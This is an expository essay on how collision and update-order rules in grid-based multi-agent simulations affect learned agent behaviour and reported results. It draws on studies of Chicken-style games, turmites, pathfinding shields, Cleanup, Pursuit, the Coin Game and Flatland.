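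All of these learners faced bounce back and a penalty together, so their scores alone cannot show which behaviours depend on the rule. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012) uses a different rule. In its version of the shared-goal game, called Chicken, a coin toss picks the winner when both agents enter the same cell. Colliding carries no penalty, though an agent loses 1 point for each move. Munoz de Cote and Littman calculated what agents would do under each assumption instead of training them, and they changed other settings too, so any difference in behaviour may not be due to the rule alone.

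The endless collisions disappear in Munoz de Cote and Littman's version of Chicken. Two optimistic agents still both go for the middle, but a coin toss always lets one through, and they average 42.7 points each. An endless collision in that game therefore requires both the optimistic algorithm and a rule that stops everyone. Munoz de Cote and Littman also designed a grid called Compromise, in which neither agent can reach its goal unless the other steps aside. There the optimistic agents block each other until the game ends, because the coin toss settles only contests for the same cell, and agents that try to pass through each other both stay put.

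Whether agents stand still depends mainly on their algorithm. Agents that assume the worst never move and score 0, both in Compromise and in a simpler grid where the two only need to get past each other. The coin toss does not get them to move because a hostile agent could sit on the goal, and each wasted move loses a point.

Under both rules, one agent takes the middle and the other yields, but the yielder's incentives differ. In the correlated equilibrium that Munoz de Cote and Littman calculated for Chicken, one agent took the middle and earned 88.3, while the other tried the side route and earned 43.7. Two worst-case agents that both contested the middle also earned 43.7 each. When a coin toss settles collisions, the yielder therefore gains nothing by yielding, because contesting the middle earns it as much as the side route, with its half-open barrier. Under bounce back, it would get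 nothing by contesting the middle against an agent that always goes, so yielding is clearly better.

The rule can change which classic dilemma a grid represents. Another of Munoz de Cote and Littman's grids imitates the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each agent can go for a shared goal in the centre, two steps away, or its own goal, three steps away. If both choose their own goals, each earns 88.3. If both choose the centre, the coin toss gives each 46.5 on average. If only one chooses the centre, it earns 94 and the other loses about 2 points in wasted moves.

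If bounce back replaces the coin toss and the other numbers stay the same, two agents that both insist on the centre never get there. The game continues with probability 95% after each step, so it lasts 20 steps on average and each agent loses an average of 20 points. The payoffs become 94 for going alone, 88.3 when both give way, about −2 for giving way to an agent that insists, and −20 when both insist. That order makes the game Chicken. An agent facing a rival that insists now does better by giving way, whereas under the coin toss it did better by contesting. This calculation assumes that agents stick to one plan throughout, but a training run might also find plans that switch.

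The learning algorithm also affects the outcome when the rule stays fixed. Hu and Wellman's method, Nash Q-learning, estimates both agents' rewards for every joint action and assumes that both will play a Nash equilibrium of those estimates. Pairs using it were more likely to reach the best joint path than pairs of ordinary Q-learners. When only one agent used it, both still did better than two ordinary Q-learners. Learning always converged in the game with separate goals, which has a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the shared-goal game, which has three. The contested cell also has three equilibria under mutual blocking, and two agents that aim for different ones can collide or both hold back.

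### Changing only the blocking rule

Turmites allow a cleaner comparison because their instructions never change. In *How important are updating schemes in multi-agent systems?*, Fatès and Chevrier (2010) updated all turmites at once and varied only what happened when several tried to enter one cell. They ran each rule from the same starting position. When turmites could share cells, they repeated a 28-step cycle. When blocked turmites stayed put but still turned, the two built separate paths away from each other. When blocked turmites neither moved nor turned, they built a square that kept growing. A different starting position ended in a deadlock at step 60.

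In the later study, Belgacem and Fatès explain how such a deadlock works. Two turmites stand at opposite corners of a two-by-two block, and the other two cells are empty. Both turn toward the same empty cell and block each other. Each also flips the colour of its own cell, so at the next step each turns the opposite way and both face the other empty cell. They block each other again, the colours flip back, and the sequence starts over.

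Either of two small changes breaks the deadlock. If blocked turmites cannot turn, the colour under each one still flips, so on the next attempt each heads away from the contested cell. If the program updates the turmites one after the other, the first has already moved by the time the second tries. A blocked step therefore does not have to cause a deadlock, as long as something else changes that leads the agents to try something different.

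Such a lock can take a long time to appear. Belgacem and Fatès placed two turmites 52 cells apart, one facing west and one facing north. The pair locked only at step 11,539, so a test of ten thousand steps would have missed it. Each extra 4 cells of distance delayed the lock by 104 steps.

### Deadlock among trained agents

Pathfinding offers one of the clearest examples of changing the collision rule for trained agents. A trained pathfinding policy usually takes the area around one agent as input and gives a probability for each of five actions (moving in one of four directions or waiting). Designers add a *collision shield*, a program that changes colliding actions before they take effect. The common version makes every colliding agent wait, which is the same rule as mutual blocking.

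*Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept the trained policies and replaced this naive shield with one based on *priority inheritance*. The new shield handles agents in order of priority, and each reserves its preferred cell. If a lower-priority agent is in that cell, it must immediately find another cell to move to, and it temporarily inherits the higher priority so that it can push others aside. If it finds nowhere to go, the first agent tries its next choice. Agents far from their goals start with high priority, and an agent's priority falls to zero when it reaches its goal.

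They tested both shields on a 32-by-32 grid with random obstacles, using an established network called MAGAT and a much smaller network of their own. The table gives the share of runs in which the agents reached their goals. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Agents | MAGAT, naive shield | MAGAT, priority inheritance | Small network, naive shield | Small network, priority inheritance |
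|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | – | 88% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% | – | 59% |
| 300 | – | 0% | – | 0% |

With the naive shield, the small network could handle only about ten agents. The difference between the networks at 50 agents, 90% against 0% with this shield, almost disappears under priority inheritance. A researcher who compared the two only under the naive shield would conclude that just one of them had learned to coordinate.

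Veerapaneni and colleagues saw two reasons for the improvement when they watched the runs. Under the naive shield, mainly the agents at the edge of a crowd could move, and those inside took longer to get out. Agents resting on their goals also blocked others, whereas priority inheritance lets a passing agent push them aside.

The new shield uses more information than a coin toss or a simple block. The naive shield receives one chosen action per agent, while the new one receives the probabilities of all five actions and can give an agent its second choice. The policies also were not trained under the new shield, so the experiment measures how well the same policies work under each rule. It does not show whether agents that learned under priority inheritance would become more aggressive.

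Randomness helped here too. The new shield worked better when it tried an agent's actions in a random order, weighted by the policy's probabilities, than when it always tried the most probable action first. With the fixed order, pairs of agents often moved back and forth between the same few positions without making progress.

Agents can also get stuck when they share a reward. In the simulator Overcooked, two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen and cannot stand on the same tile. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained some agents to imitate human players and found that these agents sometimes got stuck. They added a rule that makes a stuck agent take random actions. A partner in the way is only one possible cause of getting stuck, but random actions eventually change the state, as exploration does in the two-agent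 example. The score then reflects both the policy and the added rule. Since both cooks earn the same reward, pushing toward the same tile is not a sign that either is trying to beat the other.

Random escape moves are a form of detection and recovery, one of three approaches to deadlock that Müller (2025) describes in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*. The other two are prevention, which rules out deadlock in advance, and avoidance, in which agents avoid it as they move. In Müller's simulations of warehouse robots, learned strategies did better than fixed rules in complex, congested layouts, particularly when the robots trained together but acted separately. In open layouts, fixed rules remained competitive and needed less computation. An agent has little reason to learn to yield where it rarely meets others, so a test in an open space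 may show little about how the same method performs at a doorway.

A *social law* prevents conflicts by restricting which actions agents may take. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-by-two grid. One agent starts in the northwest cell and wants to reach the southeast, and the other wants to go the opposite way. Each earns 1 for arriving, but if they meet in a cell, they enter a dead end and both get 0. Either agent can travel through the northeast or the southwest corner, so without a law neither can be sure of avoiding a crash. If the law allows only clockwise moves, they use different corners and both arrive.

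Fernandez and colleagues measure how well a law works by letting each agent plan as if the others did nothing. Let E be the reward an agent expects from its best plan under that assumption. The environment is α-robust if every agent receives at least αE when all of them carry out such plans together. Under the clockwise law, α is 1, because each agent receives the full reward it expected. A strict law can raise α while lowering E. For example, cars limited to 10 miles per hour rarely interfere with one another, but every journey is slow.

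The law would still be necessary if bounce back replaced the dead end, because two agents that always chose the same corner would block each other at every step and score 0. Under the clockwise law, the agents never collide, so the conflict resolution rule does not matter. Keeping out of each other's way is not deference here, because neither agent has the option of entering the other's path.

### Courtesy or fear of a penalty

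An agent trained under mutual blocking may learn to wait at a doorway while another goes through. This looks polite even if the agent waits only because it earns more that way. In a stricter sense, courtesy would mean yielding even when the agent would earn more by contesting.

In the narrow passage in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, each agent prefers that the other yield. But an agent that expects the other to go has good reason to wait because of the penalty for sharing a cell, not out of this kind of courtesy.

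However, an agent may yield even without a collision penalty, because a blocked attempt at the contested cell achieves nothing and earns less than the outside option. The penalty determines the agent's choice only when the outside option is 0.

Researchers could separate these explanations by retraining the agents under altered rules.

- If an agent yields with the penalty but contests without it, the penalty was the reason.
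- If it still yields without the penalty but contests once a coin toss decides collisions, it had been yielding because the block made contesting pointless.
- If it yields even under a coin toss that would pay it more, neither explanation is enough. Its reward may include the other agent's gains, or it may not have explored enough to discover that contesting now pays.

Researchers need to retrain the agents after changing the rule, because an agent with a fixed policy can't learn from the new rewards and will usually keep yielding. They should also test each agent alone. An agent that still avoids the item may have learned to avoid the place itself, perhaps because it received many penalties there early in training.

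Polite-looking behaviour can also arise with no penalty for colliding. In Compromise, Munoz de Cote and Littman found a correlated equilibrium in which agent A stands on B's goal while B walks past to a corner. A then returns to its starting cell, and B waits there in the corner until A has left the goal. Both are now three steps from their own goals, and they arrive together. Munoz de Cote and Littman describe B as keeping "a respectful distance", which signals to A that it is safe to move. B waits because A will not head for its own goal while B might reach B's goal first. The agents earn 68.2 and 70.1 points, compared with 0 if both stand still, although neither is rewarded for the other's success.

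## Fixed priority and hidden agent order

Mutual blocking takes some care to program, because the program has to compare all the attempted moves before it moves any agent. A shorter program loops through the agents and moves each one before checking the next. As in Alice and Bob's race for an empty square, the agent that comes first in the loop gets the square, and the other acts on an outdated observation. This code has no explicit priority rule, but as long as the list of agents stays in the same order, the loop gives earlier agents fixed priority over later ones.

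Such a loop has a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which a program processes events that should count as simultaneous. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Agent Environment Cycle Games* that in practice it is very hard to keep a program from favouring agents early in the list.

Agents respond to a priority whether or not anybody intended it. At the contested cell, agent 1 would learn to go every time and agent 2 to take its outside option. Separate learners also split into a taker and a yielder under mutual blocking, so the split alone does not show that there is a hidden priority. Comparing training runs should distinguish the two cases. Under mutual blocking, chance early in training determines which agent becomes the taker, so each should get the role in about half of the runs, whereas under a hidden priority agent 1 should get it nearly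 every time.

A shared policy can hide the priority. Suppose both agents use one policy and their observations do not include their place in the list. In a collision, one agent gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the policy learns from an average of 0.5, just as it would if a coin toss picked the winner. That is more than the 0.2 from yielding, so the policy learns to contest the item every time. The contesting rate is 100% and the average reward is the same under both rules. But under fixed priority, agent 1 always gets the item and agent 2 never does, which a researcher would notice only by counting each agent's rewards separately.

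Researchers can also look for a hidden priority without training anything. They take a state and a joint action, exchange the agents' labels while leaving the positions and moves as they were, and run the step again. If σ stands for the exchange of labels, a program that treats the agents alike satisfies

T(σs′ | σs, σa) = T(s′ | s, a)

for every state, joint action and next state. Mutual blocking passes this test, and so does a fair coin toss, since each agent still wins half the time. The loop fails it. When agent 1 stands west of the cell, the western agent gets in, and after the exchange the eastern one does.

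### A river that depends on labels

Terry and colleagues found a failure of this kind in an open-source version of Cleanup, a popular grid game. Agents in Cleanup earn reward by collecting apples, but apples grow only if the agents clean a river. An agent cleans by firing a beam up to five tiles ahead, plus two more beams from the tiles on its left and right. Each beam passes over clean river tiles, cleans the first dirty one it reaches, and stops there. The program fires the agents' beams one after another, always in the same order.

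The example has two agents and two dirty tiles. The "near cleaner" can reach only the near tile. The "far cleaner" has both tiles in its line of fire, but its beam reaches the far tile only if the near one is already clean. Both agents choose to clean.

| | The near cleaner is agent 1 | The far cleaner is agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 fires | It cleans the near tile | Its beam stops at the near tile and cleans it |
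| Agent 2 fires | Its beam passes over the near tile and cleans the far one | The near tile is already clean, and the far one is out of reach |
| Tiles cleaned | 2 | 1 |

The positions and actions are the same in both columns. If the program had computed both beams from the state of the river at the start of the step, both would have stopped at the near tile, and the agents would have cleaned one tile whatever their labels. In one of the two orders, the loop lets the agent that fires second clean an extra tile, so an early place in the list is not always an advantage.

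This example shows that the fault changes the state of the game. Terry and colleagues did not train agents in Cleanup under both orders, so it is unknown whether the fault also changed the policies that anyone's agents learned. It could have, since agents that clean more tiles with the same effort get more apples, and agents have less to fight over when apples are plentiful. The size of any such effect would depend on how often two agents' beams line up in this way.

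The fault affected only the cleaning beams, which do not harm agents. When two agents tried to enter the same cell, the program picked one at random, so a researcher who had tested only the movement rule would have found it fair. According to Terry and colleagues, the fault had gone unnoticed for years.

### Order and credit in Pursuit

Terry and colleagues did train agents in a second game, Pursuit. Eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders that move at random. When pursuers or the edges of the map enclose an evader on all sides, each pursuer that helped gets 5 points. In the original program, the pursuers moved first, then the evaders, and the program checked for captures only after both had moved. An evader could therefore escape even after the pursuers had moved into the right positions.

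The evaders were deliberately made to move late to make the game harder, but this also makes it harder to learn from. If an evader slips away one time in five, the same good move earns 5 points four times and nothing the fifth time, and the pursuers cannot tell that the failure was bad luck. Terry and colleagues switched two lines of code so that the reward no longer depended on the evaders' later move. They trained pursuers with a shared policy four times under each order. With Ape-X DQN, a common learning method, the new order did better every time and raised the total reward by an average of 22.03%. With PPO, another common method, the average gain over four runs was 16.12%.

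These gains may not come from better learning alone. In the example with an escape rate of one in five, a good move earns an average of 4 points when the check comes late and 5 when it comes early, which is 25% more reward with no improvement in the pursuers' play. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to score both sets of trained pursuers under the same order.

The Pursuit experiment is the clearest evidence that a small change in the order of events can alter training results. But the pursuers cooperate and the evaders do not learn, so the experiment concerns how a program assigns credit, not which rival wins a conflict.

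### Ties in the Coin Game

A hidden priority between two agents turned up in the Coin Game, which *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) describes as a common benchmark for agents with partly opposed interests. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid that holds one coin, either red or blue. Whoever collects the coin gets 1 point. If the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Two agents that take every coin therefore gain nothing on average, while both do well if each collects only its own colour.

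Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the game in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* to test LOLA, a method in which each agent considers how its behaviour will affect the other's next learning update. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. When both agents used LOLA, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour. The figure fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its actions.

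The program behind these results gave every tie to the red agent. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found this when they rebuilt the game. They say that bugs such as this one make the original results irreproducible, but they do not attribute the problem to ties alone. They warn against comparing their scores with the original ones, both because of the bugs and because they used a different form of LOLA, shorter episodes and a larger network.

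In their own version, two agents that step on a coin together both collect it, which is how they read the original paper's illustration of the game. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tie rule, under which both agents get 1 point and the coin's owner also loses 2, for a net loss of 1. In earlier experiments, Zhao and colleagues split the coin evenly.

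The table gives the payoffs of a single tied move. The last row assumes that an even split halves the owner's loss as well as the reward. Tossing a coin for the whole reward would give the same average payoffs.

| Tie rule | Red coin: Red, Blue | Blue coin: Red, Blue | Average over both colours: Red, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red always wins (original code) | +1, 0 | +1, −2 | +1, −1 |
| Both collect (Zhao and colleagues; Lee and colleagues) | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |
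| Even split (earlier experiments by Zhao and colleagues) | −0.5, +0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each rule also determines how much an agent gains by joining the other on a coin instead of staying away. Suppose Blue is about to take a red coin. Under the original rule, Red loses 2 points if it stays away and gets 1 if it joins, so joining improves its payoff by 3. Joining Blue on a blue coin improves Red's payoff by 1, but Blue gains nothing by joining Red on a coin of either colour. Under a rule that lets both agents collect, joining improves either agent's payoff by 1, whatever the coin's colour. Under an even split, joining is worth 1.5 points on an agent's own coin and 0.5 on the other agent's.

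Under the original rule, Red therefore gained from contesting, while Blue gained nothing. Blue also had no reason to defer unless it could use the time better elsewhere. It was in the same position as agent 2 under fixed priority with an outside option of 0.

Ties can also be very common. Zhao and colleagues tested their agents against a fixed program that always takes the shortest path to the coin, whatever its colour. If two copies of that program play each other and tie for a coin, they end up in the same cell, equally far from the next coin, so they keep tying for the rest of the episode. Under the original rule, Red would then collect every coin, gaining 1 point per coin while Blue lost 1 on average. Under a rule that lets both agents collect a tied coin, each would average 0.

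Learned policies are less regular than this, and one wasted move is enough to separate the agents. Cooperating agents rarely tie, since each leaves the other's coins alone. The tie rule should therefore matter most for pairs that take every coin, such as the ordinary learners that Foerster and colleagues compared with LOLA.

The main evidence against a large effect is a remark by Zhao and colleagues, given without figures, that splitting the coin gave "very similar results" to letting both agents collect it. An even split halves the payoffs in a tie, so the remark suggests that training is not very sensitive to their size. But both rules average 0 and treat Red and Blue alike, so the comparison does not test a rule that always favours one agent. None of the three papers reports a training run that changes only that.

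Versions of the game also differ in which coins appear. Foerster and colleagues gave each new coin a random colour, while Zhao and colleagues alternated the colours. Lee and colleagues kept one coin of each colour on the grid at all times. An agent can then leave a contested coin for the other one, so it has a better outside option than in a game with a single coin.

### Trains in numerical order

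Users of Flatland, a simulator of trains on a grid, noticed the hidden order, and some exploited it. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to find better ways of rescheduling trains after disruptions such as breakdowns. The simulator moved the trains one at a time in the order of their numbers. According to AIcrowd's issue-tracker entry *Unordered close-following agents*, it updated its table of occupied cells after each move. A train could therefore enter a cell that a lower-numbered train had just left, but not one that a higher-numbered train was about to leave. Erik described this as a design choice on the project's forum, in *Spawning of agents seems to work diffrent in the second step*.

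The order wasted track because trains could travel close together only when the lower number was in front. In a randomly arranged line, about half of the neighbouring pairs meet that condition, and the other half need an empty cell between them. That comes to three cells for every two trains, so a third of the line is empty. According to AIcrowd's *Unordered Close Following*, closing the gaps could get up to 50% more trains through a junction in the same number of steps. Many of the entries based on conventional planning already avoided the problem by sending trains off in the right numerical order. AIcrowd believed this would be harder for learning agents but reported no test of it.

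AIcrowd's *Synchronization of agent steps* describes two remedies the developers had considered. The first was to keep every cell closed for at least one step after a train left it. This would treat all trains alike, but it would require a gap between each train and the next, so a line of trains would be half empty. The second was to check all the moves before carrying any out. Two trains might then try to enter the same cell, and the developers thought of treating this as a crash that ends the run. They decided this was too big a change for a competition already under way.

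The version they eventually adopted considers all the moves together. At each step, the program builds a graph in which cells are points and attempted moves are arrows. If the train at the front of a line stops, the program traces the arrows backwards and stops every train behind it. The Flatland Association's current documentation, *flatland.envs.agent_chains module*, calls this component MotionCheck. The forum announcement, *Train Close Following*, introduced the change for the competition's second round.

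Trains can now follow one another in any order, but if two try to enter the same empty cell, for example where tracks merge, the train with the lower number gets it. The same rule determines which train enters the map first when several start from one cell. Flatland used to handle following and contests with one rule and now has a separate rule for each, but it still fails the label test at junctions.

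In a few tests AIcrowd ran, the change seemed to improve the training of existing models slightly. It gave no figures and did not measure how often trains blocked one another. The remaining priority is at least public, so planners and learning agents can take it into account.

### Making the order explicit

Terry and colleagues propose making the order in which agents act part of the game. In their *agent environment cycle game*, one agent observes and acts, the program may update the world, and then the next agent observes and acts. The list of agents can change during play, so the model also covers games in which players lose a turn or the direction of play reverses. PettingZoo's interface is based on this model.

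The model also splits rewards by turn. After each turn, every agent receives the reward that turn produced for it, and an agent's reward for an action is the total it receives up to its next turn. Terry and colleagues developed the model after finding the problem in Pursuit, and they use it to explain that problem. Assigning each part of the reward to a turn separates what comes from the pursuers' moves from what depends on the evaders' moves.

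In Cleanup, explicit turns would let a near cleaner that acts second see that the near tile is already clean, so it need not waste a shot. Terry and colleagues say that such an interface prevents these bugs entirely. It does keep agents from acting on outdated observations, but the agent that moves first still has the advantage in a race for a square. If both agents in Cleanup fire anyway, the number of clean tiles still depends on which fires first.

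Explicit turns can also change the game. Under mutual blocking, the contested cell has an equilibrium in which each agent goes for the item 80% of the time and earns 0.2 on average. If agent 1 moves first and agent 2 sees the result, agent 1 takes the item and earns 1, a gain of 0.8 from its place in the order. Agent 2 finds the cell full and takes its outside option, which earns it 0.2.

A hidden loop and visible turns lead to the same payoffs once both agents have learned their roles, but agent 2 does better with visible turns when agent 1 is unpredictable. Suppose agent 1 leaves the item alone 10% of the time. With a hidden loop, agent 2's best choice is to yield every time, which earns it 0.2. With visible turns, it can take the item whenever agent 1 has left it and yield otherwise, so it earns 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 on average.

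In other games, the agent that moves second has the advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who sees the other's choice can win every round. Making a simultaneous game turn-based may therefore help either agent, depending on the game. Shuffling the order at each step spreads the advantage among the agents, but one of them still has it at every step.

Visible turns also affect measures of aggression. An agent that sees a full cell has no reason to try to enter it, so failed attempts disappear from the log. The same agent might have contested the cell often in a simultaneous game. It would look more deferential with visible turns, even though only the information it has when choosing has changed.

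Agents can take turns without revealing their actions, however. Terry and colleagues prove that every simultaneous game has an equivalent game with turns. Their proof adds a list of chosen actions to the state. On its turn, each of the N agents writes its action into the list, and nothing else in the world changes. The agents' observations leave the list out, so agent 2 learns nothing about agent 1's choice. After N turns, the program takes one more step, applying the joint action with the original transition function T and giving out the rewards. These N + 1 steps have the same result as one step of the simultaneous game. Terry and colleagues compare this to a card game in which players lay their cards face down one at a time and then turn them over together.

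They also prove the reverse, that a turn-based game can be written as a simultaneous one. They include whose turn it is in the state. Every agent then submits an action at every step, but only the current agent's action has any effect.

The two models can therefore describe exactly the same games, and choosing in turn does not by itself give either agent an advantage. The outcome depends on what agent 2 knows when it chooses and on when agent 1's move takes effect.

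| Design | What agent 2 knows when it chooses | When agent 1's move takes effect | Who gets the contested item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden loop | The state before the step | Before agent 2's move | Agent 1, whenever both go |
| Visible turns | Whether agent 1 has taken the item | Before agent 2 chooses | Agent 1, unless it leaves the item |
| Turns with hidden choices | The state before the step | Together with agent 2's move | Whoever the conflict resolution rule favours |

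According to Terry and colleagues, turns of either kind can slow a simulator down because the program has to make a separate call for every agent. The slowdown can be significant with thousands of agents. Turns with hidden choices also still require a conflict resolution rule, because two agents may choose to move into the same cell before the program applies either move.

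## Random winners and random order of execution

If a simulator favours agents by label, a programmer can settle conflicts at random instead, either by drawing a winner for each conflict (random arbitration) or by shuffling the list of agents before every step (random execution order).

The two methods treat following differently, which can affect a third agent when two others compete for a cell. Suppose A and B both try to enter an empty cell, while C tries to enter the cell that B is leaving. Under random arbitration, A and B each win half the time. C moves whenever B wins, so C also moves half the time. Under random execution order, the three agents act in one of six equally likely orders.

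| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Enters | Stays | Stays |
| A, C, B | Enters | Stays | Stays |
| B, A, C | Stays | Enters | Enters |
| B, C, A | Stays | Enters | Enters |
| C, A, B | Enters | Stays | Stays |
| C, B, A | Stays | Enters | Stays |

A and B still each win half the time, but C now moves only a third of the time. In the last row, C stays put because its turn comes just before B moves out of the way.

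The effect is much larger in a queue. Suppose a line of agents with no gaps tries to step forward into free space. The agent in place k moves only if the program handles the first k agents in order from front to back, which happens with probability 1/k!. The second agent therefore moves half the time, the third one time in six and the fourth one time in 24. On average, about 1.7 agents advance, however long the queue is. If the program checks all the moves together and allows following, the whole queue advances.

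Shuffling the list is like drawing numbered balls from an urn without putting them back, according to *Asymmetric exclusion processes with shuffled dynamics*, which studies the method in a model of pedestrians. Some programs put each ball back, so an agent can act twice in one step or not at all. With two agents and two draws, each agent misses a quarter of the steps on average. Radax and Rengs (2010), in *Timing matters*, describe how this choice changed the results of Robert Axtell's model of how firms form. With replacement, the model closely matched American data on firms' sizes and growth rates, but without replacement, the relationship between size and growth reversed.

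### Rules that look fair but are not

*Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Methods for Agent-Based Simulations on the GPU* (Yang, Andelfinger and colleagues, 2018) describes how a general-purpose rule should settle conflicts when a model does not specify one. Exactly one agent should get the contested resource, so agents cannot block each other. The result should be the same whenever the program runs with the same random seed, the number that starts its sequence of random draws. The rule should also give all agents that want the same resource an equal probability of getting it, whatever their state. For example, it should not systematically favour cars entering a road from one direction.

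A rule can treat all labels alike and still favour some states. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a grid whose cells are numbered row by row from the top left. Agents can move to any of the eight surrounding cells, and when several want the same cell, the one coming from the highest-numbered cell wins. An agent moving up and to the left therefore beats every possible rival, while one moving down and to the right loses to any rival and must choose another target. As a result, agents tend to drift toward the top left. They derived this drift from the numbering and did not measure it.

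The drift should be much stronger upward than to the left. Suppose an agent has one rival, equally likely to come from any of the other seven cells around the target. On average, the agent wins 86% of conflicts when it moves up or diagonally up, and 14% when it moves down or diagonally down. It wins 62% when it moves left or diagonally left, and 38% when it moves right or diagonally right. Swapping two agents' labels would not reveal this bias, because priority depends only on where they stand.

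Yang and colleagues remove the bias by giving agents new random priorities at every step. If the program draws the priorities only once, the same agents win throughout the run, which is fixed priority with a random list. Fatès (2014), in *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata*, calls the two versions "random sweeps" and "fixed sweeps". A fixed order can be a deliberate choice. *Two dimensional outflows for cellular automata with shuffle updates* (2015) interprets it as when each pedestrian takes a step, so the walker whose foot lands first gets the space.

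How often the program redraws the order can also change what agents learn. Suppose a new item worth 1 appears in the contested cell at each of 100 steps. If the program draws one order for the whole episode and the agents do not know it, both try for the first item. A loser with memory can then infer that it will lose every later collision, so it does best to take its outside option of 0.2 at each remaining step. The winner earns 100 and the loser 19.8, an average of 59.9. If the program draws a new order at every step, both agents keep trying for the item and each earns 50 on average. Redrawing the order makes earnings more equal, but it removes the reason to defer, so the loser at each step forgoes the 0.2 it could have taken.

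### What chance leaves in place

A fair draw removes any advantage from an agent's label if the program uses it for every kind of conflict. Cleanup, however, picked movement winners at random but fired its beams in a fixed order. Contesting a cell is still worthwhile under a fair draw, so both agents still always try to enter it.

Some crowd models combine a lottery with mutual blocking. *Two dimensional outflows for cellular automata with shuffle updates* explains that a model moving all pedestrians at once must select who gets a contested space, but can also, with some probability, let nobody move. Physicists call this friction, and it slows the crowd more as conflicts become more frequent. It may be realistic, since people who reach a narrow exit together can get in each other's way.

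At the contested cell, moderate friction would waste items without making agents more restrained. If nobody gets the item in a fraction f of collisions, each agent's expected payoff from a collision is X = (1 − f)/2. This stays above the outside option of 0.2 until f reaches 60%. With f at 50%, for example, both agents still go every time, but each earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. With f at 80%, X is 0.1, and in the symmetric equilibrium each agent goes 89% of the time.

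Lotteries also make it harder for agents to learn what contesting is worth. A coin toss pays 1 or 0, which averages to the same 0.5 that splitting the item always pays, but after n collisions an agent's estimate of that average is typically off by about 0.5/√n. If the outside option is worth 0.2, it is 0.3 below the average, and this gap is twice the typical error after about 11 collisions. If the outside option is worth 0.45, the gap is only 0.05, and reaching the same ratio takes 400 collisions. Until then, an agent may yield because it was unlucky, and a researcher could mistake this for a settled tendency to defer.

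Random execution order adds noise even to uncontested moves. In the three-agent example, C sometimes fails to move even though B leaves. The failure doesn't show whether C chose poorly or came too early in the order. The pursuers had a similar problem when evaders escaped after a good move.

### A weighted lottery for pathfinding

A lottery can give agents unequal chances. *SCRIMP* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) trains agents to find paths through crowded grids and uses a weighted lottery when two or more try to enter the same cell or two try to swap places. The winner makes its move, and each loser draws a new action from its own policy, excluding the action that caused the conflict.

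Two quantities determine the weights. The first is the predicted effect on the team's future reward of letting a given agent move while the other chooses again. The second is the agent's distance from its goal, as a share of the total for all agents in the conflict. The distance term favours agents that still have far to go, because an agent close to its goal may be blocking the only way past. A softmax function turns the combined scores into probabilities. If two agents score 1 and 0, for example, the first wins with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%.

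Wang and colleagues found that always choosing the agent with the highest priority worked slightly worse than drawing from these probabilities. They give no figures or explanation. One possible reason is that the predictions are imperfect, and a program that always follows them can repeat the same mistake every time the same agents meet in the same positions. A random draw eventually gives the other agent a turn. Veerapaneni and colleagues saw a similar problem in their shield, where a fixed order of actions often left pairs of agents moving back and forth.

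Wang and colleagues also compared the weighted lottery with two other rules, using 128 agents on a 40-by-40 grid with increasing numbers of obstacles. Under one rule, all colliding agents stopped and received a penalty of 2. Under the other, the program picked a winner purely at random and the losers chose again. Letting losers choose again worked much better than stopping everyone, but agents trained with purely random priority still learned worse final policies than those trained with the weighted lottery. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "unknown instabilities".

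This is one of the few experiments that bear on how a conflict resolution rule affects learning. However, the version that stopped everyone also used a different penalty and gave losers no second choice, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of how the program picks a winner. The agents also shared a policy and worked as a team, and the experiment measured how often all of them reached their goals. A rule that helps a team get through a crowd may affect rivals differently, since rivals have no common reward that could be used to weight the lottery.

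### The dispute over acting at the same time

Random execution order affects who wins a conflict, and it also means that agents no longer all act on the same state of the world. Researchers who study the evolution of cooperation have disagreed since the early 1990s about how much this timing matters.

The dispute began with a simulation that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. Players fill a grid and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector playing a cooperator gets b, which is greater than 1, and all other payoffs are 0 or close to it. After each round, every player copies the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Nowak and May found that cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely in changing patterns. Players don't compete for cells or items, so the simulation has no conflict resolution rule,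 and the dispute is only about when players update their strategies.

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that players in nature have no common clock. They repeated Nowak and May's simulation on a 99-by-99 grid that started with a single defector in the centre. When all players updated together, the same symmetrical pattern appeared. When players updated one at a time in random order, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same thing happened from any starting grid with at least one defector.

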